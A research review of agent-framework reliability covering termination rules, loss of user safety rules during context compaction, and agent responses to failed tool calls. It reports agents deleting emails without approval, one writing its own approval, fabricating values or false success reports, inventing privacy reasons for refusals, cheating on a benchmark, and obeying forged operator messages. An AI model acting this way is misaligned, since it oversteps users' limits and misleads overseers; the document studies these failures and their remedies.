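The revised checker then examined 835 valid configurations. It found 88 with no stop rule and 95 with only an iteration cap, which would cut the agent off instead of letting it finish. Another 300 relied on CrewAI, LangChain or AutoGen to stop the agent, so the configuration file alone does not show when the agent stops.

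The 88 are possible faults, because a developer may have put the stop rule in Python code next to the file. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% are false alarms. However, the 50 findings that Liu checked by hand concerned missing prompts, models and step limits, and in 23 of them the value was set elsewhere. CrewAI accounts for 441 of the 835 files, so the totals mostly reflect how people configure that framework.

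### Termination rules that did not work as expected

Even an explicit stop rule can fail. *My Agent is not stopping even i use TERMINATE*, by sunilsvsnlr, describes an AutoGen team in which one agent wrote queries and the other executed code. The code ran successfully, but the team did not stop despite the TERMINATE keyword. A reply suggested writing a termination condition for that application.

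*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar problem in LangGraph, from a February 2024 issue in which a supervising agent kept calling the same worker even after choosing "FINISH". It also cites a January 2025 report that AutoGen's official tutorial on termination conditions did not terminate as expected. Both reports concern old releases, and a single user's report may reflect a mistake in that user's program.

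Some failures are more firmly confirmed. Chen and colleagues studied 861 reports from 13 frameworks and built Apsis, another tool that checks agent workflows before they run. In open-source projects, it found 36 previously unknown bugs that the maintainers fixed or confirmed. Two of them, both in LangGraph projects, were caps that could never take effect. One program counted a sub-agent's failures but reset the counter whenever it set up the sub-agent again. The other put its step check in code that the loop never reached. A developer reading either program would have found a limit and might have assumed that it worked.

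The frameworks' own checks would not have helped much. Chen and colleagues ran them on 135 workflows with known bugs of various kinds, and every workflow passed.

An agent that crashes can also keep a team from reaching its stop rule. Microsoft's *Stop run when an error occured in a group chat*, an AutoGen update, ends the team's run with an error if a participant or the chat manager fails. Before the update, the team would presumably have kept waiting for a reply, and a cap on messages can't end a run if no more messages arrive.

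Nested graphs make it less clear which steps a limit covers. In *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?*, a developer asked whether the steps of a LangGraph graph inside another graph count towards the outer graph's limit. Without knowing this, a developer can't work out how many steps a sorter and a cleaner in separate subgraphs may take in total.

### What the next agent or a scorer sees at the cap

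Suppose the cleaner reaches a working cap after deleting 600 of the 1,140 newsletters the user approved. The mailbox is in the same state however the framework responds, but the record of the run differs.

| Response at the cap | What the next agent receives | What a scorer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Nothing, unless other code catches the error | An error and no answer |
| Forced final answer | A normal-looking message from the cleaner | A run that appears to have ended normally |
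| Partial result | The messages so far, perhaps ending with "50 deleted" | An unfinished conversation, with or without a stated reason |

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK raise an exception when a run reaches its limit. This makes the early stop hard to miss, but the next agent can't tell from the error alone that 600 messages are gone. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a LangGraph developer asked how a parent agent could recover from such an error and whether the error records the last node that ran. Without that information, a parent agent might restart the whole task. A scorer might mistake the exception for a technical fault and discard the run.

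When an agent reaches the iteration limit, CrewAI prompts it for its best answer. LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, blocks further tool calls at its limit, so the model has to reply in text and the agent doesn't fall silent. A good final answer would report that 540 newsletters remain. If the agent instead said the clean-up was complete, the next agent would have no reason to doubt it.

No experiment described here measured how often forced answers are false, but a related test is somewhat concerning. Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model still needed and indicated that another system was responsible for the unfinished step. Across nine model set-ups, the rate at which models reported the unfinished task as complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. LiveKit's rule also removes tools, but it doesn't reassign the remaining work. Because the 64.4% reflects both changes, the effect of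 a forced answer alone could be much smaller.

AutoGen's message condition stops the team after a set number of messages, leaving the conversation up to that point. The next agent can see that the cleaner was deleting in batches if the handoff includes those messages. If it receives only the last one, "50 deleted" could refer to the final batch or to the twelfth with more remaining. A stop reason stored separately from the conversation would show whether the cleaner had finished or reached the message limit.

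Scorers can miss an early stop even when they test the outcome. In *Integration test* (2024), li-boxuan reported a test that passed although the agent did not consider its task finished. The developer suspected the agent had run out of iterations and suggested recording such runs as errors. Similarly, a test that checked only whether the newsletter folder had shrunk would pass the cleaner even though it still had 540 messages to delete.

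### Evidence of actual harm

The most direct evidence is of wasted time and money. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which Devin, a coding agent, spent more than a day on a deployment task it could not complete. They also cite a $47,000 bill from a loop between agents that should have cost less than $50. That figure comes from a blog post. In the LangGraph code they give for the incident, an analyst and a verifier call each other forever, but LangGraph's long-standing default limit would have stopped that code after 25 steps. Either someone must have raised the limit, or the real program must have differed from the example.

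Hou and colleagues judged from the code that 65 of the 68 loops in the IAL-Scan study could run up charges for model calls, 19 could fill the context window, and five could use up the requests that an outside service allows. They did not observe any of these effects in a live run.

The documented cases show agents repeating work. The LangGraph supervisor, for example, called the same worker again after the task was over. Whether that does any harm depends on the worker's tools, as with the repeated deletion command in the mailbox example. None of these reports documents a duplicate deletion or payment caused by a missing limit, so that harm is inferred from how the loops work. None of the studies ran the same agents with and without a cap, so they also don't measure how a cap affects the rate of harm.

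## Do safety instructions survive when the conversation is shortened?

When software shortens a conversation, it often drops safety instructions that appear only in that conversation. Agents that had obeyed such an instruction then break it in a sizeable share of runs. The size of the loss depends on the shortening method, and one method avoided the loss entirely in a direct comparison.

### Four ways to shorten a conversation

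In the mailbox example, the user's first message is where the user tells the agent not to delete anything without approval. Suppose 300 messages follow before the conversation reaches its limit.

The simplest method, truncation, keeps only the newest messages, so the rule is certain to disappear. OpenAI recommends it for tasks that are independent of each other and depend mostly on recent steps.

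Keeping both ends of the conversation deletes only the middle, so the approval rule is preserved. But if the user had added an instruction in message 150 to leave the accountant's emails alone, the agents would lose it.

When a conversation is summarised, the rule remains only if the model writing the summary includes it. OpenAI says one advantage of summaries is that the agent "remembers" commitments and constraints across long sessions. Software can also summarise in layers, first condensing each stretch of the conversation and then condensing those summaries, so the rule has to be kept in every layer.

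Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, compared the four methods by how often an agent broke a rule given at the start of a session:

| Method | What happens to the rule | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest | Deleted | 38% |
| Summarise in layers | Kept only if every layer includes it | 36% |
| Summarise | Kept only if the summary includes it | 26% |
| Keep both ends | Kept word for word | 0% |

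Deleting the rule did not lead to a violation every time because an agent without the rule may still happen to act within it.

### The Governance Decay experiment

Chen's main experiment used ConstraintRot, a set of nine tasks with the same structure. A message states a rule, a long stretch of harmless work follows, and then a request arrives that the agent cannot carry out without breaking the rule. The agent responds with a single call to a simulated tool, and a program checks the call for anything the rule forbids, such as an email address outside the company. The request contains everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information.

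Five of the rules are company policies that a model could not guess. They ban emails to outsiders, emails in languages other than English, status reports by email, database commands outside one region, and purchases above $100. The other four cover actions that models often refuse anyway: destroying a production database, reading a private security key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs.

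Chen ran seven models on the nine tasks under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 episodes. The three most important conditions were a session with no rule, one with the rule still visible, and one in which a model had summarised the history before the final request.

| Model | No rule | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
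| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a visible rule. After compaction, the overall violation rate was 30%, still below the 47% for agents that never had a rule, so some summaries must have preserved it. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, and Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look normal. But DeepSeek's difference could easily be chance, since it broke the rule in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction and did the forbidden task in 10 of 27 with no rule. The evidence for the overall effect is much stronger. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

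Violations rose by 50 points on the five company-policy tasks but by only 6 on the four tasks that models tend to refuse anyway. Testing whether an agent will leak a social security number on request would therefore miss nearly all of the problem. The mailbox user's approval rule is the kind of instruction at risk, because deleting old newsletters is a normal, helpful action that only this user's request forbids.

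Chen then asked another language model to judge whether each shortened conversation still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 conversations that kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 that didn't. These figures include deliberate attempts to bias the summaries against the rule, which anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to do. When three judges re-scored 81 of the episodes, their majority verdicts gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%. One of the three marked the rule as missing every time, so its verdicts were useless.

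These results fit a simple formula. Let *q* be the share of conversations that lose the rule, *v*₁ the violation rate among those, and *v*₀ the rate among conversations that keep it. Then:

harm rate = *q* × *v*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *v*₀

Here *q* is 315/405, or 0.78, *v*₁ is 0.38 and *v*₀ is 0, which gives a harm rate of 30%. That rate could be lowered by a summary that keeps the rule more often or by an agent that acts more cautiously without it.

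Long conversations can make models less reliable even when nothing has been deleted, so Chen checked whether length alone explained the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an unshortened conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and 0% of the time when the rule was put back into the same summary.

The place where the rule was written mattered as well. Many frameworks send the model a system message, a set of standing instructions separate from the conversation, and compaction usually leaves it alone. Chen put the same policies in four places, using three models and the five company-policy tasks:

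| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Stored memory entry | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

A developer can therefore protect a rule by writing it into the system message, but only if they know the rule in advance. The mailbox user gave their rule in an ordinary message, so it did not have this protection.

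### Summariser or agent?

One model can write the summary and a different model can act on it. To test the two roles separately, Chen had three models write summaries, then ran all three as agents on each model's summaries. Each figure below is the violation rate over 15 sessions.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
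| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of sessions. DeepSeek, the worst agent of the three, broke it in only 13% when GLM wrote the summary. Across the agents, the average violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's.

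Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser is well supported, but Chen goes too far in concluding that they don't depend on the agent. The agent matters less than the summariser, but given the same DeepSeek summaries, the agents' violation rates still ranged from 33% to 93%. Averaged over all summaries, Claude broke the rule about half as often as DeepSeek.

A summary's length also affects whether the rule survives. As Chen cut the maximum from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarizing raised violations from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

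### An inbox with 460 emails

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment very similar to the mailbox example. This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared stopping signals. They started from an incident reported in February 2026, in which Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email.

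The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. The delete tool worked without any approval check. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then wrote something like "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

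The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). With *q* = 0.75, *v*₁ = 0.37 and *v*₀ = 0.08, the formula above again gives 30%. The close match with Chen's result is partly luck, since the models, tasks and conversation lengths all differ.

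The hundred sessions are also not fully independent, because the researchers made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each summary five times with different wording. The experiment therefore tested only 20 summaries. The finding that no deletions happened before compaction also rests on 20 runs, so the true rate of these early deletions could still be above 10%.

In a second set of 100 continuations, the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually removed eight emails. Losing the rule explains much but not all of the harm in this experiment.

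### How often summaries keep a user's rule

To find out whether the inbox case was typical, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called CONPACT. They wrote 15 constraints of the kind users add to a request, such as drafting emails without sending them or searching the web before every answer. They inserted each one at the start of 50 conversations of about 100,000 tokens, with separate sets for chat, tool use and research. Then they shortened the conversations in several ways and had a model judge whether the constraint was still there. A human checked a sample of 50 summaries and agreed with the model on all of them.

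On average, 17% of the constraints remained, but the share varied widely with the method and the type of conversation. Keeping only the five newest messages preserved almost none. Summaries by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, kept about 9%. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% overall, ranging from 98% on the research conversations to 7% on chat with the same prompt.

Several things improved the odds:

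- **A shorter conversation.** With 10,000 tokens of tool use before compaction, retention reached about 90%.
- **A later position.** In one set-up, a model kept 36% of constraints from the start of the conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.
- **Emphasis.** Marking the instruction as an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% in one test.
- **Repetition.** Stating the rule up to about ten times helped quickly, but the benefit levelled off at around 30.

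The wording of the summary prompt had a less consistent effect. OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for constraints and preferences, did better than a general-purpose prompt from Anthropic on tool use and research, but not on chat. Adding an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised two models' retention on chat from 1% to 25% and from 3% to 38%, but both still lost most of the constraints.

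Results were similar in 126 conversations with naturally occurring constraints, taken from real software issues that coding agents had worked on. No method kept more than 29% of the constraints.

CONPACT also casts doubt on the idea that a visible rule is enough. In one test, the agent could respond freely and call tools, and a judge scored whether it complied with six of the constraints:

| What the agent received | Compliance |
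|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 28% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 32% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

Wang and colleagues measure how much of the constraint's effect remains by comparing these rates:

effective retention = (summary − no constraint) / (constraint added at the end − no constraint)

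With the rates above, this gives (32 − 28) / (99.7 − 28), or about 6%. The summary removed nearly all of the rule's influence. But even with the whole history available, the agent ignored the rule in about a quarter of the judged cases. Chen's agents never did, perhaps because their conversations were much shorter. A developer who turns compaction off and relies on a very large context window may still see violations.

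### What agents do once the rule is gone

Losing a rule does no harm unless the agent then does something the rule forbade. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by removing the rules on purpose. They studied 1,800 runs by five models in FORGE-BENCH, a simulated environment that covers 16 kinds of ordinary office and technical work. Every task had a permitted way to finish, and nobody in the scenario tried to mislead the agent.

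In one comparison, agents received the full conversation, a summary that kept the rules, or a summary that left them out. Each version was run 100 times across four tasks. Agents took a forbidden action in 0% of runs with the full conversation, 0% with the summary that kept the rules, and 87% with the summary that omitted them. In the production-rollback task, for example, the omitted rule told the agent to wait for the release owner's approval before restoring an older version of a program. The summary still mentioned the goal and the available version, and all 25 agents went ahead without waiting.

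The 87% figure is at the upper end because Ying and colleagues chose four tasks that had produced many violations earlier, and their prompts pressured the agents to finish. Across all ten tasks from that earlier round, the violation rate was 62%, and restoring the rules reduced it to 0% in 250 matched runs. A separate study of six other tasks found a rate of 55% without the rules and 9% with them, so there too agents sometimes broke rules they could see. Agents committed no violations when the environment had no forbidden action that worked.

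In terms of the formula, Ying and colleagues set *q* to 1 and measured *v*₁. Their results are strong evidence that a missing rule causes violations, because nothing else changed. They don't show how often a real summariser would leave the rule out.

### Which instructions disappear

The overall survival rate for instructions is more reassuring in real sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and a second model checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a different judge.

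Summaries omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They omitted 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which describe what it should leave alone. Most safety instructions belong to the last two groups. For example, "Ask me before deleting" is a process instruction, and "don't touch the accountant's emails" is a scope exclusion.

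Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, so it may leave out rules about conduct even though it needs them to continue correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from the files it has written, but a forgotten instruction may have appeared only in the original conversation.

The researchers saw the same pattern in their own runs of ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one. The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold whose summary prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. That average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth.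 GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Losses build up more slowly than a fixed risk per summary would predict. If every summary had the same 31% chance of dropping each remaining rule, about 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth summary. Rules that survive the first summary seem less likely to be dropped later, probably because some models write better summaries than others.

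In the same runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the study's three benchmarks whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lower setting and two or fewer at the higher one. A default threshold can therefore multiply the opportunities to lose a rule with little change in benchmark scores, so a developer might never notice.

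When agents cheated on ProgramBench, they started before the conversation was first compacted, while the rules were still in their context, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. This is evidence against a simple link between lost rules and harm.

### CrewAI, LangGraph and AutoGen

Most of this evidence comes from compaction code that the three named frameworks do not use. Chen and Ying's group wrote their own, Wang's group borrowed prompts from OpenClaw and Anthropic, and Salle's group worked inside OpenCode. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and the 300-word limit produced far fewer violations than the tightest limit, so a framework that allowed several pages might do better still. But summaries can be short even without a word limit. Neither prompt in CONPACT sets one, and the models still reduced 100,000 tokens to fewer than 900.

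Chen did run some smaller tests with frameworks' own components, 20 sessions for each combination:

| Component | Model | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising node in a LangGraph graph | DeepSeek-V4 | 65% |
| Summariser from LangMem, LangChain's memory library | DeepSeek-V4 | 95% |
| Summariser from LangMem | GLM-5.1 | 70% |
| AutoGen context object that keeps the newest messages | DeepSeek-V4 | 100% |

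The GLM result is the most informative because GLM was perfect in the main experiment. A model that writes safe summaries with one summariser can lose the rule with another. The other three rows use DeepSeek, one of the two most affected models, so they are closer to a worst case. All of these tests used a single agent. In a team, one agent might keep a rule that another has lost, or might lose the rule before handing on the task.

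The table also doesn't show default behaviour, because the LangGraph summarisers are add-ons and none of these experiments tested CrewAI's summariser, which is on by default.

CrewAI promises to retain key information when it summarises a conversation, but doesn't specify whether that includes a user's rules. It advises turning summaries off for some work, including code review and financial analysis. Compaction can also go unnoticed. CrewAI issues a warning when it summarises, but advises developers to turn on detailed logging, which is off by default, to see how it manages the context.

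CrewAI may summarise a newly released model's conversation after fewer than 7,000 tokens. CONPACT suggests each early summary would be fairly safe, but there would be many of them. If each kept the rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of conversations would still have it after ten summaries. Salle's results suggest the real decline would be slower.

According to LangChain's documentation, its standard summariser has no default trigger, so developers who add it must also decide when it runs. It keeps the newest 20 messages and summarises the rest, but limits how much text it passes to the summarising model. If that limit cuts off an opening message that contains a safety rule, the model never receives the rule, and no prompt could make the model keep it.

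The default prompt gives little protection to a rule that does reach the summarizer. In Supermodel Tools' *summarization.py*, a copy of LangChain's source file from February 2026, the prompt is a request for the information most important to "continue working toward your overall goal". It has sections for the session's intent, choices and conclusions, and artifacts such as files. According to a comment, the artifacts section prevents silent loss of information about artifacts, but no section is specifically for rules or prohibitions. A careful model could still record an approval rule as part of the session's intent.

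Rules in the system message are safer. According to a reply in *Summarization Middleware*, a thread on LangChain's forum, the summariser works only on the list of messages, and LangChain adds the system message separately at each call. This fits Chen's finding that compaction did not affect rules in the system message. LangChain also lets developers use a different model for the summaries, and its example uses gpt-6-sol as the agent and gpt-6-luna as the summariser. Developers may choose the summariser for its price, but Chen's tests of different model pairings suggest that the choice also affects safety.

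With the standard summariser, the agent cannot recover the deleted messages. Deep Agents first writes them to a file and puts the file's location in the summary. As LangChain points out, an agent that suspects it has forgotten something can then look it up, if it has a tool for reading files, but an agent that has lost the approval rule may have no reason to look. Task scores did not improve when Salle and colleagues added a similar file to OpenCode, though scores alone would not show whether agents recovered any rules.

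### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The software copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot alter, puts the exact wording back into the conversation after every compaction, and checks at each step that it is still there. Constraint pinning requires no changes to the model or its tools.

In the main experiment, pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. It also did not make agents overcautious. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in the ordinary history. The method still worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones.

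The summariser in Strands Agents has an option of this kind, `pin_first`, but it is unset by default. LangGraph developers can get much the same protection by storing rules in the system message.

Deciding what to pin is harder. Chen's method needs a rule that the software can quote, so it cannot protect an understanding the user never put into words. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list. The list captured 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the type of conversation, and raised compliance after compaction from about 54% to 93–96%. The model did worst on constraints about actions, such as asking for approval, and caught 83% of those in chat. It would also miss rules from company documents or other agents, because it reads only user messages.

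A pinned rule can also conflict with later messages. When a message in the recent conversation falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that only the operator could change pinned rules lowered the rate to 10%. Chen argues that the model cannot reliably distinguish a real update from a forged one when both arrive as text, and that operators need a separate channel for changing rules.

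Even without a forged message, an agent can break a rule that is still in its context. In 13 sessions, the inbox agent still deleted emails after the user had repeated the instruction. An approval check in the delete tool would have blocked those deletions.

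## What do agents report when a tool fails?

Agents usually report a tool failure when the message they receive marks the call as an error. They more often present a false answer as fact if the message marks the call as a success but contains no usable value. The tool, the code that connects it and the framework's defaults determine which message the agent receives.

### Three routes for one failed call

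Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent for their savings balance. The model requests a lookup, and the framework runs it while the database is down.

If the lookup code raises an exception and nothing catches it, the run ends and the customer gets an error page or no reply, but not a false balance. LangGraph's ToolNode lets such exceptions through by default. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, reports that version 0.0.15 of the OpenAI Agents SDK also ended the run after a tool error. The benchmark's developers changed this default so that the agent received the error and could continue, and reported the change. If they had kept the default without mentioning it, readers could have blamed the model for runs that a single tool error ended.

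The framework may instead catch the exception and add a message such as "Error: account service timed out" to the conversation. This signals the failure to the model, which can then try again or tell the customer that the balance is unavailable.

The lookup code may also handle the timeout itself and return a result with the status "ok" and an empty balance field. The framework passes this to the model like any other result. The empty field is the only sign that something went wrong, so the model may tell the customer that the balance is zero.

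These silent failures can arise anywhere between the agent and the service. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore treats the agent, the wrapper code, the API (the interface a service offers to other programs) and the tool as one chain in its audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools.

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 harmless failures on ten servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The servers returned three of the failures as successes and mentioned the problem only in the text. They marked the other 18 as failures with a field or error code, but no field gave the specific cause or showed whether repeating the call was safe. Mehan avoided overloads, timeouts and half-finished actions, so three in 21 is not an estimate of how often servers return failures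 as successes in practice.

Some tool failures give no error and look normal. An API may ignore a filter it does not recognise and return a larger result, which *SilentProbe* (2026) calls a silent drop. An agent that asks for a customer's payments in March could then receive the total for every month. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with plausible but wrong filter names, and ten of them ignored at least one without warning. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. An eleventh API silently returned fewer records than requested.

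### A benchmark in which every tool call fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, personnel records, flights and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The agent must call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable result.

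A larger model from the same family as the main test model gave each response one of four labels. If the balance lookup returned the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!", the labels would apply as follows:

| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the true reason | "The lookup returned an unreadable balance." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "Privacy rules stop me from viewing balances." |
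| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "It shows #Zx!!, which may be corrupted." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "Your balance is $2,940." |

Let *F* be the number of fabrications, *U* the number of unfaithful refusals and *N* the number of failed calls. Then:

dishonest rate = (*F* + *U*) / *N*

"Dishonest" describes the response and does not imply that the agent intended to deceive. The task failure rate is always 100% because the value is unavailable. The harm rate is the share of runs with a dishonest response.

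Repeating "#Zx!!" as the balance also counts as fabrication. Sethi and colleagues do not give separate rates for repeated and invented values, although a customer would probably notice that "#Zx!!" is an error but believe "$2,940". A program that reads the agent's answer could mishandle either value.

The main results cover 688 of the questions. The other 336 fall outside the tool's stated purpose, so an agent that blames the tool's limits could be right. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its "deployment" prompt, written to resemble an operator's instructions, included an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A neutral prompt left that instruction out.

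| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsignalled** | | |
| A redaction mark in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| **Signalled** | | |
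| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, the agent gave no dishonest responses to the 172 signalled failures. The 45.3% rate is for the worst type of unsignalled failure, and the average across all six unsignalled types is about 19%. Across all eight failure types, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications.

### What the frameworks' own prompts do

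Sethi and colleagues also audited the prompts that nine agent frameworks ship, each fixed to a particular version of the code. None told the model what to do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result. They then measured the dishonest rate under three of these prompts:

| Prompt | Dishonest rate | Test method |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.17% | Live tool calls |
| Deployment | 14.10% | Live tool calls |
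| smolagents | 12.06% | Live tool calls |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | Replay |
| CrewAI | 24.67% | Replay |

In the live tests, the model called the tool itself and could try again, whereas in the replays it responded once to a prepared conversation that already contained the failed call. Only the smolagents rate is directly comparable with the neutral prompt's rate, and their 95% confidence intervals (6.6–18.4% and 5.9–15.1%) mostly overlap. The results don't show that a shipped prompt is worse than a neutral one.

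The CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests both used replay, so the gap between their rates is more meaningful. Sethi and colleagues observe that CrewAI's prompt has the most firmly worded instruction to give a final answer, which could explain its higher rate, but they did not test the prompt without that instruction.

The comparison of framework prompts used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models, tested without the framework prompts, also fabricated more often under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The tests ran each framework's prompt in a purpose-built loop with simulated tools and one agent, so they did not cover CrewAI's own error handling or a CrewAI team. They also give no rates for AutoGen or LangGraph.

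*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) provides the closest evidence for LangGraph. It used LangChain's standard agent, which is built on LangGraph. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models received empty, incomplete or malformed tool results marked as successes. In 56.6% of the 396 valid runs, the agent treated the result as real data. This definition is very broad because it includes reporting "no transactions found" after an empty result.

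The framework's recursion limit also affected which runs counted. Singh excluded 66 of the original 480 runs because they hit the limit, and attributed the pattern of exclusions to Llama agents that kept retrying after an unfamiliar error code. A higher limit might have let some of those agents reach an answer, honest or not, and changed the 56.6% figure.

When instructed to prioritise privacy and data security, agents invented a policy reason for refusing 3.95% of the time, up from 0.25% without the instruction. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. An operator who read such a reply would think the agent was following a privacy rule and might never look for the broken tool.

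### Marked errors do not always lead to honest reports

In more demanding tasks, the fabrication rate after signalled failures is not zero. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had another way to reach the answer if a tool failed. Across 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault, fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek but fabricated in 19.0% of runs.

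Partial data led to the highest fabrication rate, 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750. The true fabrication rate is probably higher, because in some of these runs the fault never occurred or had no effect.

Agents fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission and 13.2% of runs where it required a login, although both failures produce a clear error. Kaynar and colleagues graded answers against a known result and counted any wrong value as fabrication, so these figures may include ordinary mistakes made after the agent switched to another source. In the account-balance benchmark, the agent had no other source to try.

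One of their experiments changed only the content of the failed result:

| What the agent received | Fabricated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 60.5% |

The explicit error message lowered the harm rate by reducing fabrication. It also lowered the failure rate, probably because it prompted more agents to look elsewhere.

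Agents fabricated more often after few retries than after many. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. When they stopped agents from reasoning in text before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

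*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar gap in whether agents notice a failure at all. Across 24 multi-step tasks, six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, so part of the 58.8% may reflect a general tendency to report problems.

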